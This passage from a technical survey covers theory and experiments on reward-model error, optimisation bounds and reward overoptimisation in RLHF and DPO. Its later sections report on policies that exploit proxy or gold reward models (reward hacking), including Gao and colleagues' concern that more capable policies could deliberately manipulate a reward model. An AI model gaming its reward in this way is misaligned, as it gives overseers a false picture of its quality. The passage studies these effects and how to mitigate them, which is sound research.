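| Added by stopping after T steps | (1 − 1/M)^T + exp(−T)/β | (1/β) · (1 − β/M)^T |
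| Added if the reward is not linear | 2 × misfit | The smaller of 2 × misfit and β · KL(best log-linear policy ‖ penalised optimum) |

In the second row, the factor (1 − 1/M)^T describes reward learning by gradient descent. A feature that appears in only one comparison contributes 1/M of the loss, so each step corrects only about 1/M of the error in its weight. T therefore has to be several times M to make that error small. The policy stage converges much faster, as exp(−T), because the analysis uses a version of natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to compensate for differences in curvature.

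DPO's apparent need for more steps when β is small is probably a weakness of the proof. The theorem uses a learning rate proportional to 1/β², which cancels β from the updates to the implicit reward and leaves ordinary logistic regression.

A small β also raises DPO's error from finite comparisons. Nika and colleagues recommend a β of order √(d_p/M), which makes that error √(d_p/M), the same form as the RLHF term.

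For a fixed β and equal dimensions, they conclude that RLHF does better when M is below d and DPO does better when M is much larger than d. Neither conclusion is secure. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 in their analysis, so if the constant is 1, a bound of √(d/M) allows any loss when M is below d. If the reward and the policy use the same features, DPO's implicit reward is linear in those features, so both methods fit the same logistic regression. Exact optimisation then gives the same policy under both methods, apart from weights that the data leave undetermined, so the different powers of M must come from the proofs.

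A real difference can arise when d_p is larger than d_r, because DPO then has more weights to estimate from the same comparisons. Nika and colleagues expect this mainly in problems with many successive decisions, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

Reducing β can make the second option in the last row larger, so that row does not necessarily favour DPO. The option would shrink to zero as β falls if the KL divergence stayed bounded, but the divergence can grow. In the earlier example, short, medium and long answers had rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and the model could use only length. If the reference policy gives all three equally often, no policy that is log-linear in length gives the medium answer more than a third of the time. The second option is then 0.56 at β = 0.1 and 0.66 at β = 0.01.

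### Reward variance and training speed

The number of steps also depends on how the reward model spreads its scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of s(x, y) over the policy's own answers to a prompt. At the start of training the KL penalty has no gradient, so the gradient of the objective on one prompt is

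average over the policy's answers of (s − average s) · ∇log π(y|x).

The gradient of the expected score has length at most the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square length of ∇log π, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, the objective is almost flat, even if the scores rank those answers perfectly.

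A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small. Their first theorem proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least a constant times

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for the true reward as well as the proxy, and for general language models. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

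The actual slowdown can be much greater. Suppose a policy has a separate parameter for each of two answers and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With no KL penalty, a policy that starts by giving the better answer 0.1% of the time takes 76 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%, while the theorem's minimum time rises only by a factor of 4.5.

Two further theorems cover policies with a separate parameter for every answer. The first shows that, for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, because likely answers receive almost the same score. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises the true reward within a time inversely proportional to the initial probability of one good answer, which it scores much higher than the rest. The second theorem shows that which of two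 reward models raises the true reward faster can depend on the initial policy, since a high score has little effect on training if the policy almost never gives the answer that receives it.

Rescaling can change the variance of rewards without changing their ranking, so Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale in their experiments. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used ArmoRM, another open model, as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the initial policy and the dataset. A sixth ranked answers the same way as the gold model but with smaller differences between scores.

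| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

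Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. During the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. Policies trained on the more accurate models typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy.

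After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy correlated more strongly than either alone, at 0.94. These figures give only limited evidence that variance matters more than accuracy, because among the five learned models, higher variance always went with higher accuracy on the policy's own answers. Only the artificially compressed reward helps distinguish their effects.

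A second experiment used four public reward models and several initial policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward model that produced the highest gold reward varied with the initial policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but this lead did not carry over to gold reward. It was the least accurate of the four on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, scoring 65.4 against 90.9 for the best.

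## Which error dominates at which scale

To compare the errors, we need them in one sum. The nearest thing to a single theorem with all the terms comes from Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*. Their method fits a reward model to M comparisons and trains the policy by natural policy gradient, starting rollouts from partial answers in the reference policy's data. With each answer treated as a single action and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the suboptimality gap, without the KL penalty, is

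(√W(μ) + √W_max) · (reward error) + 2√W(μ) · (value error) + 2 ln W(μ)/√T + β ln W(μ).

W(μ) is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference policy. W_max is the largest such ratio for any policy within T/β nats of the reference policy. The reward error shrinks as 1/√M. The value error, which comes from estimating the reward a partial answer will lead to, shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rollouts.

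As Chang and colleagues point out, more steps or a smaller β reduce the last two terms but raise W_max. For a loss of at most 0.1 against a policy with W(μ) = 16, they recommend about 27,700 steps and β = 0.012, so W_max has to cover every policy within 2.3 million nats of the reference policy. They say the required number of comparisons grows only as the inverse square of the target loss, but W_max also depends on the target and could grow much faster.

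The proof overstates how far the policy can move. The update formula implies that no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was, however long training lasts. In this example, that keeps the policy within 83 nats, but an answer could still become 10^36 times as likely. The theorem also assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, and it uses a single starting prompt and no clipping term.

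*On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) bounds the squared gap by a sum of even more terms, including ones for steps, samples, approximation error and network width. The width term shrinks only with the inverse sixth root of the width. Reducing that term to 0.01, which corresponds to a gap of 0.1, would take a width of 10^12, even ignoring the factor that multiplies it.

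### One case in numbers

Neither theorem gives usable figures, so the calculation below combines separate lemmas into a bound that is not itself a published theorem. It bounds the generalisation gap of best-of-N by adding Tang and colleagues' sampling term to the shift term C · e, where C = N/√(2N − 1). It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.05, τ = 10, δ = 0.05, one rollout per prompt and a reward error e of 0.1. The clipping bias is negligible because a best-of-N policy almost never produces a log-ratio above 10 or below −10.

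| | Sampling term | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift term alone | – | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| Total, 1,000 prompts | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| Total, 10,000 prompts | 0.059 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| Total, 100,000 prompts | 0.019 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.15 |

With 1,000 prompts, the shift term exceeds the sampling term from N = 7 onward. With more than about 3,500 prompts, it does so even at N = 1, where the policy has not changed. At N = 256 the shift term exceeds 1, so the bound rules nothing out, however many prompts are used.

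These thresholds depend on e and on the proof. If the reward model were ten times as accurate, the sampling term at 10,000 prompts would stay the larger one up to N = 69. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once instead of twice lowers the threshold of 3,500 prompts to about 740.

The case suggests three regimes, each with its own remedy.

| Regime | Where it occurs in this case | What lowers the bound | What does little |
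|---|---|---|---|
| Few prompts | Fewer than 3,500 prompts and a small N | More prompts | More comparisons |
| Strong optimisation | N of 7 or more at 1,000 prompts; any N above 3,500 prompts | Smaller N, or comparisons of the policy's own answers | More prompts |
| Misspecified reward model | e stops falling as M grows | A richer reward model, or less optimisation | More comparisons of the same kind |

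The few-prompts regime is wider when developers use the evaluation prompts to choose a policy. Picking the best of 20 policies fixed in advance raises the sampling term at 1,000 prompts from 0.19 to 0.25, so the shift term does not exceed it until N = 13.

The bound on prompt error is much looser if the policy was trained on those prompts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the policy's compressed size as the complexity term, with each bit adding ln 2 (about 0.69). It covers tasks where a program can check the answer, so it needs no reward-error term. With 10,000 prompts and rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a prompt error below 0.1 requires a policy that compresses to about 280 bits or less, and guaranteeing even an error below 1 requires one that fits in about 3.6 kilobytes. Language models are far larger than that, but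 if the starting model is treated as known, only the change made by training has to fit.

In the misspecified regime, Nika and colleagues' bound includes a constant term equal to twice the misfit. C does not multiply this term, because the misfit is the largest error on any answer rather than an average. The term can still be too large to be useful. In the earlier example where people like medium-length answers and the reward model can use only length, the misfit is 0.5, so the term alone equals 1.

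### How many comparisons stronger optimisation needs

If e falls as 1/√M, M must grow in proportion to C² to keep C · e constant. For best-of-N, C² is about N/2, so twice as many candidates require twice as many comparisons. For any policy, C² is at least exp(D), so M must grow at least as fast as exp(D). With C · e held constant, D can therefore grow at most as fast as log M, so ten times as many comparisons allow at most about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

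Best-of-N comes close to this limit. If the log-ratios of a policy's answers follow a normal distribution, C² equals exp(2D), and ten times as many comparisons allow D to grow by only 1.15 nats. A separate information-theoretic argument, covered later with the experiments on comparison data, also leads to log M.

The table shows the largest N that keeps the shift term at or below 0.3, assuming that 10,000 comparisons give an e of 0.1. The last two columns include an error floor of 0.05 from misspecification, and the errors are combined by adding their squares.

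| Comparisons, M | Largest N, no floor | D, in nats | Largest N, with floor | D, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 1.9 | 17 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 179 | 4.2 | 54 | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 1,799 | 6.5 | 69 | 3.2 |
| 10 million | 17,999 | 8.8 | 71 | 3.3 |

With the floor, nearly all the benefit comes from the first 100,000 comparisons. The logarithm alone would still allow 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in M, but a developer who saw only the first two rows might attribute the slowdown to it.

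The starting point of 10,000 comparisons is an assumption, and the theory would require far more. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) states the linear reward bound with an explicit constant of 8. With 4,096 features and reward differences of at most 1, that formula gives about 340 million comparisons for an e of 0.1, or about 5 million if the constant were 1. The theory is more reliable for predicting how M must grow than for predicting its absolute size.

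### How many steps to train

The case above leaves out optimisation error because best-of-N has no training steps. Estimates of that error differ enormously between analyses. The table compares three analyses, ignoring unspecified constants. The first two rows are Li and colleagues' published rates, the third is the step term from Chang and colleagues with W(μ) = 16, and the last two are from Nika and colleagues with M = 10,000 and β = 0.05. The target of 0.01 is n^(−1/2) for n = 10,000 prompts.

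| Training method | Term | Value at T = 10,000 | Steps to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | T^(−1/4) | 0.10 | 10^8 |
| Stochastic gradient ascent | T^(−1/8) | 0.32 | 10^16 |
| Natural policy gradient | 2 ln 16/√T | 0.055 | 310,000 |
| Natural policy gradient, exact | exp(−T)/β | below 10^(−1000) | 8 |
| Gradient descent on the reward model | (1 − 1/M)^T | 0.37 | 46,000 |

For stochastic gradient ascent, 10^16 steps would mean a trillion passes over 10,000 prompts. The exact-gap calculation based on Li and colleagues' own assumptions gives only about 10,000 steps. The methods also require different amounts of computation per step, so a developer cannot use these counts to decide how long to train.

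The direction of the trade-off is clearer. Longer training reduces the optimisation error but moves the policy away from the reward model's data, which raises the shift term. For example, suppose the reference policy's answers to one prompt have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each training step multiplies an answer's probability by exp(0.01 × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is a natural policy gradient step without a KL penalty. The policy's loss against a comparison policy μ is then at most the constant C(μ) · e plus the sum in the last column, where e is again 0.1.

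| Steps | Score below the maximum | C | Shift term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 300 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 930 | 0.11 | 2.16 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 3.87 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 7.07 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The bound is lowest at about 930 steps. Training to convergence would more than double it, even though the proxy reward would keep rising. A KL penalty limits this increase. With β = 0.05, training would converge to the policy that unpenalised training reaches at 2,000 steps, where the sum is 0.37.

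With a better reward model, optimisation should stop later. In this example the best number of steps is proportional to e^(−2/3), so if e falls as 1/√M, the best number of steps grows as the cube root of M. The best N in Huang and colleagues' bound for best-of-N follows the same rule, apart from a logarithm. With 1,000 times as many comparisons, the best number of candidates grows about tenfold and the bound falls to about a tenth. The table of allowable N permits about 1,000 times as many candidates for the same increase in comparisons, because it uses all of the extra accuracy for stronger optimisation.

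### What a large bound does not show

An upper bound limits an error without estimating it, so the error with the larger bound may be the smaller one. With 1,000 prompts and N = 4, the sampling bound is 0.19 and the shift bound is 0.15. But the more realistic sampling margin calculated earlier was 0.025, while a reward model that overrates every answer by 0.1 has a reward error of 0.1. The regimes therefore show which guarantee fails first, and a developer would have to measure the errors to know which is largest.

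The shift term is the loosest, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step assumes the worst-case correlation between reward errors and probability ratios. At N = 64 the term is 0.57, but if the errors average zero on the training data and the correlation is 0.1, the true average error is 0.056. It is also not certain that stopping training early is best, since longer training would keep improving the policy if the reward model overrated every answer by the same amount.

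Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the root-mean-square error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative. Since they also prove that the worst case occurs on some problems, a better bound has to assume more about the errors. For example, suppose the errors on the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation e. The inequality behind the PAC-Bayes bound then limits the average error of any policy at divergence D to

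e · √(2D).

This grows far more slowly than C · e. The last row of the table uses a summarisation experiment by Chang and colleagues, who trained Pythia-2.8B with PPO to summarise Reddit posts. That row is calculated on the assumption that e is again 0.1 and that the reference policy wrote the reward model's training answers.

| Policy | D, in nats | Worst-case bound, C · e | Bound with normal errors |
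|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Best of 64 | 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Best of 256 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| PPO on summaries | 16.3 | at least 350 | 0.57 |

A worst-case bound of 350 allows any outcome. GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy's summaries to human-written ones 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the model before preference training. GPT-4 is only a stand-in for human judgement, but the result shows that a policy can move well beyond the range where the worst-case bound is informative and still improve.

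The assumption about errors also changes how many comparisons a developer needs. Under the worst-case bound, keeping the shift term constant while going from best-of-64 to the divergence of the PPO policy requires at least 380,000 times as many comparisons. With normal errors, M only has to grow in proportion to D, so about five times as many are enough. Nobody has shown that real reward errors are normal this far from the training data, and the tests by Kwa and colleagues could not determine whether they are.

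An appendix by Chang and colleagues takes an intermediate approach. It replaces the probability ratio with the largest average error that any reward function in the class could have on the policy's answers, relative to its error on the training data. For a linear reward, this depends on how far the average features have moved. If the features are uncorrelated and training shifts the average of only one feature, by three standard deviations, the average error is at most 3e, even if some answers have become billions of times more common.

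## Experiments on true reward as optimisation proceeds

In the worked examples above, the bounds were lowest at an intermediate number of candidates or training steps. True reward does not have to peak there, so researchers have tested whether it does by measuring it throughout optimisation.

### Replacing the labellers with a reward model

Measuring true reward with human labellers takes many labels, because policies often differ only slightly, and a whole curve takes many such measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the labellers with a large "gold" reward model. The researchers fit a smaller proxy reward model to the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, optimise a policy against the proxy, and score the policy's answers with both models. Because the gold score counts as the true reward, the difference between the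 two average scores measures the proxy's average error on those answers.

Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and held out a tenth for validation. Each label favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels had none of the randomness assumed in the Bradley–Terry model. Afterwards they rescaled the proxy scores to match the gold model's confidence and shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

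One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 candidates, a description of a tornado from 100, and a description of a pothole from 30,000. The tornado answer had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold model scored the pothole answer slightly above the sponge, so it makes mistakes too. The design cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

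### Two curves with a peak

Let s = √D, where D is the KL divergence from the reference policy. Here s is a distance, not a reward model's score. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for the gold reward under best-of-N and another under reinforcement learning. Both formulas contain two positive constants, α and β. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.

For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is α − 2βs, which reaches zero at s = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln s, which reaches zero when ln s = α/β − 1. The rest of the table follows by substitution.

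| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | s(α − βs) | s(α − β ln s) |
| Distance s at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance s at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

The peaks are broad, so a developer who can locate the stopping point only roughly would lose little of the gain. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-N would peak at about 147 candidates, but any number between 25 and 1,400 would keep at least 94% of the maximum gain.

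Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying different ones on their data, not by deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores in new experiments up to N = 60,000. Although this is 60 times as many candidates, s rises only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the prediction reached about 30% further along the curve.

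Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve a similar result, so a divergence found to be safe for best-of-N is a poor guide to when to stop PPO. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

### Steps, data and model size

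Without a KL penalty, D grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so s grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The fitted curve therefore describes how gold reward changes over a training run. Stopping at half the number of steps that maximises gold reward would give 85% of the peak gain, and training for twice that number would give 61%. After 2.7 times that number, the policy would be no better than when it started.

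More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the held-out labels barely better than chance. To check whether these models had trained for too few steps, Gao and colleagues ran four epochs on 2,000 comparisons. The validation loss was 0.684, against 0.686 after one epoch and 0.693 for random guessing, and the gold reward did not improve. One epoch on 8,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and raised the gold reward substantially.

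Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the peak later and higher. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that a more accurate reward model justifies more optimisation. The constants changed less regularly with the number of comparisons. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes, Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for data size, so a joint law in M and D came only in later work.

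Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so it gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward selects partly for true reward and partly for noise. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. This noise makes the gold curve less steep than the proxy curve, and they attribute the difference between the proxy's slope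 and α to it.

However, such noise can never make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline, and therefore β, to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained only on short and medium answers might overrate long ones.

For best-of-N, the loss from the β term in the fitted curve grows in proportion to D. This is far slower than the worst-case bound, which grows at least as fast as exp(D/2), but faster than the bound for normally distributed errors allows. That bound limits the average error to a fixed multiple of s, whereas the fitted gap between proxy and gold scores eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of s. Either the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution or the curves stop being accurate at large distances.

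Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating their fitted laws to much more capable systems. They expect that the laws could fail for policies able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which the policies they tested were too weak to do.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

With DPO, overoptimisation means that answers get worse as the policy moves further from the reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in DPO and two related methods, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven KL weights for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

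With all three methods, the win rate generally rose and then fell as D increased. Under the weakest KL constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of the first epoch and declined from then on. The decline began before they had trained on any comparison twice, so repeated passes over the data cannot explain it.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in D. Their best-of-N formula, a quadratic in s, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a peak but don't show which formula is right. *RePO* (2025) also reports a good fit for a method without a reference policy, after replacing s with the average reward margin during training.

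The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. This is compatible with the weak effect of policy size that Gao and colleagues found, because in DPO-type methods the policy also defines the implicit reward, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

For models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics were of little use for deciding when to stop training. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation.

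Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to answers that appear in none of the comparisons. Suppose the data contain two comparisons of answers A and B with opposite results. The DPO loss is then minimised whenever A and B have equal implicit rewards, even if the policy gives almost all its probability to a third answer that was never compared. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

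In the summarisation experiment, people supplied the preference labels but GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the decline could reflect disagreement between them rather than overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) avoids this problem by using one gold reward model both to label the data and to judge the summaries. The performance of existing methods still peaked after 30–40% of the data. The paper's own method, IS-DPO, reweights the training examples. Its performance stayed level or kept improving in later epochs, with a much lower KL divergence.

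### Ensembles and noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

The next experiment replaced the single proxy with an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. One version used the lowest of the five scores, and another used their average minus a multiple of their variance. Both are forms of pessimism, because an answer scores well only if the reward models give it consistently high scores.

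With best-of-N, the two pessimistic ensembles showed no decline in gold reward up to N = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. For proxies with 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. A plain average still overoptimised when the labels were noisy, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average. With PPO, the pessimistic ensembles reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

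In these results, best-of-N no longer has a best stopping point within the tested range, but it may have one beyond it. Five models trained on the same comparisons can all make the same mistake, and pessimism based on their disagreement would miss it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which also proposes a pessimistic form of best-of-N, cites other work in which ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

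*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also found this problem in models that control robots, using scores for both task success and safety. As N grew, the selected candidates increasingly had scores that were too high. At N = 75, choosing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, helped only modestly. No single level of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

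### When no peak appears

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns in the true reward as optimisation against a proxy becomes stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The second pattern is the only one in which it is best to stop partway, at a point the paper calls the hacking threshold. If the true reward falls throughout, it is best not to optimise at all.

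Some runs end before true reward clearly declines. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO, which repeatedly draws new pairs of answers from the current policy, to train policies to write stories. In each run, a language-model judge chose the better story in each pair. These judges had been trained on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which also rated the policies. The six highest-rated combinations of judge and policy all peaked between steps 420 and 460 of a run of about 460 steps, so their best stopping points may lie beyond the end of the experiment.

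Other runs showed a clear peak in true reward. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, a policy of the same size peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely affected the peak's position, but they measured that position by divergence instead of steps, so both results can be right.

In one comparison, late stopping reversed the ranking of two judges. The policy trained with a fine-tuned reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge finished at 542. A developer who compared only the final policies would have concluded that fine-tuning the judge was harmful.

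The most accurate judge was also not always the best one to train against. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy on human-written stories produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Both figures measure agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories, not how well a judge handles the new stories that a policy learns to write.

The gold ratings should be treated with caution. When one of the policies reached its peak gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Its gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, and Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with those votes does not make the judge reliable on a trained policy's output. A policy may therefore have begun to exploit the gold judge while its measured "true" reward was still rising, in which case people might have put the best stopping point earlier.

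### Repeated retraining of the reward model

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh labels for the current policy's answers. Suppose that training covers a total distance s in j equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, each round contributes (s/j)(α − β ln(s/j)), and the total gold reward is

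s(α − β ln s + β ln j).

Over the same distance, retraining therefore adds βs ln j. The peak is also j times as far from the reference policy and j times as high. Gains cannot keep growing like this, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds. The formula also predicts that retraining does not change the loss from ordinary noise, which they associate with α.

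Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies at similar divergences kept a positive gold reward. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

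The best approach was to pool the comparisons from every round and restart the policy from the reference policy each time. Pooling gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which accounts for part of the gain. Reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than those from the first round, so fresh answers helped too. Combining the reward models from different rounds did not match pooling the data when the models had 70 million parameters, but came close when they had 160 million.

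When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, even with new reward models. This variant is the closest to the one in Gao and colleagues' formula, but the result does not refute the formula, which assumes that each round covers only part of the distance. If every round continues past exp(α/β), the formula predicts a loss in every round. Retraining therefore does not remove the need to stop each round in time.

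*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a clearer benefit from retraining the reward model within a single run. It trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries and retrained the reward model partway through, correcting for the change in the policy's answers. The method's results matched ordinary PPO's until the first retraining, at 100,000 samples. After that, its gold reward rose significantly while ordinary PPO's stagnated.

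### Whether a KL penalty does more than stop training early

When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, every run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A heavier penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, widening the gap between them. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which may already provide some of the benefit of an explicit penalty.

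Several later results appear to challenge this finding. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, PPO produced a much better policy with a KL penalty than without one. This result is compatible with early stopping, because the paper compares finished policies and the run without a penalty may have passed through an equally good policy before it declined. With the paper's pessimistic reward model, PPO performed well without a penalty, even at a large divergence.

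Coste and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward. A pessimistic ensemble needed a weight of only 0.01, with no notable loss of reward. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the peak gold rating rose from 357 with a KL weight of 0.1 to 1,122 with a weight of 0.002, probably because the heavier penalties stopped the policy well short of the peak it could have reached.

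A more serious objection is that divergence is the wrong quantity to limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested several KL weights and found that the gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. The paper's alternative restricts the policy to answers like those in the reward model's data, and it avoided overoptimisation at larger divergences. This fits the theoretical result that KL divergence does not bound the coverage coefficient C from above. The best stopping distance therefore depends on the direction the policy moves in.

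Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise large gradients during training. They argue that a reward model's mistakes often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer causes a large change in score. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where they expect the reward model to be more accurate. Their proof assumes continuous actions instead of text, and it does not rule out flat regions where the reward model is wrong.

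In one test, they trained a small model on school mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. These problems have known answers, so the true reward did not depend on a gold model. The true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew, and the gradient penalty prevented the collapse. Across their experiments, the gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty. They also found that resetting the reference policy during training led to flatter regions and a more accurate reward, so a KL penalty with a changing reference policy can do more than stop training early.

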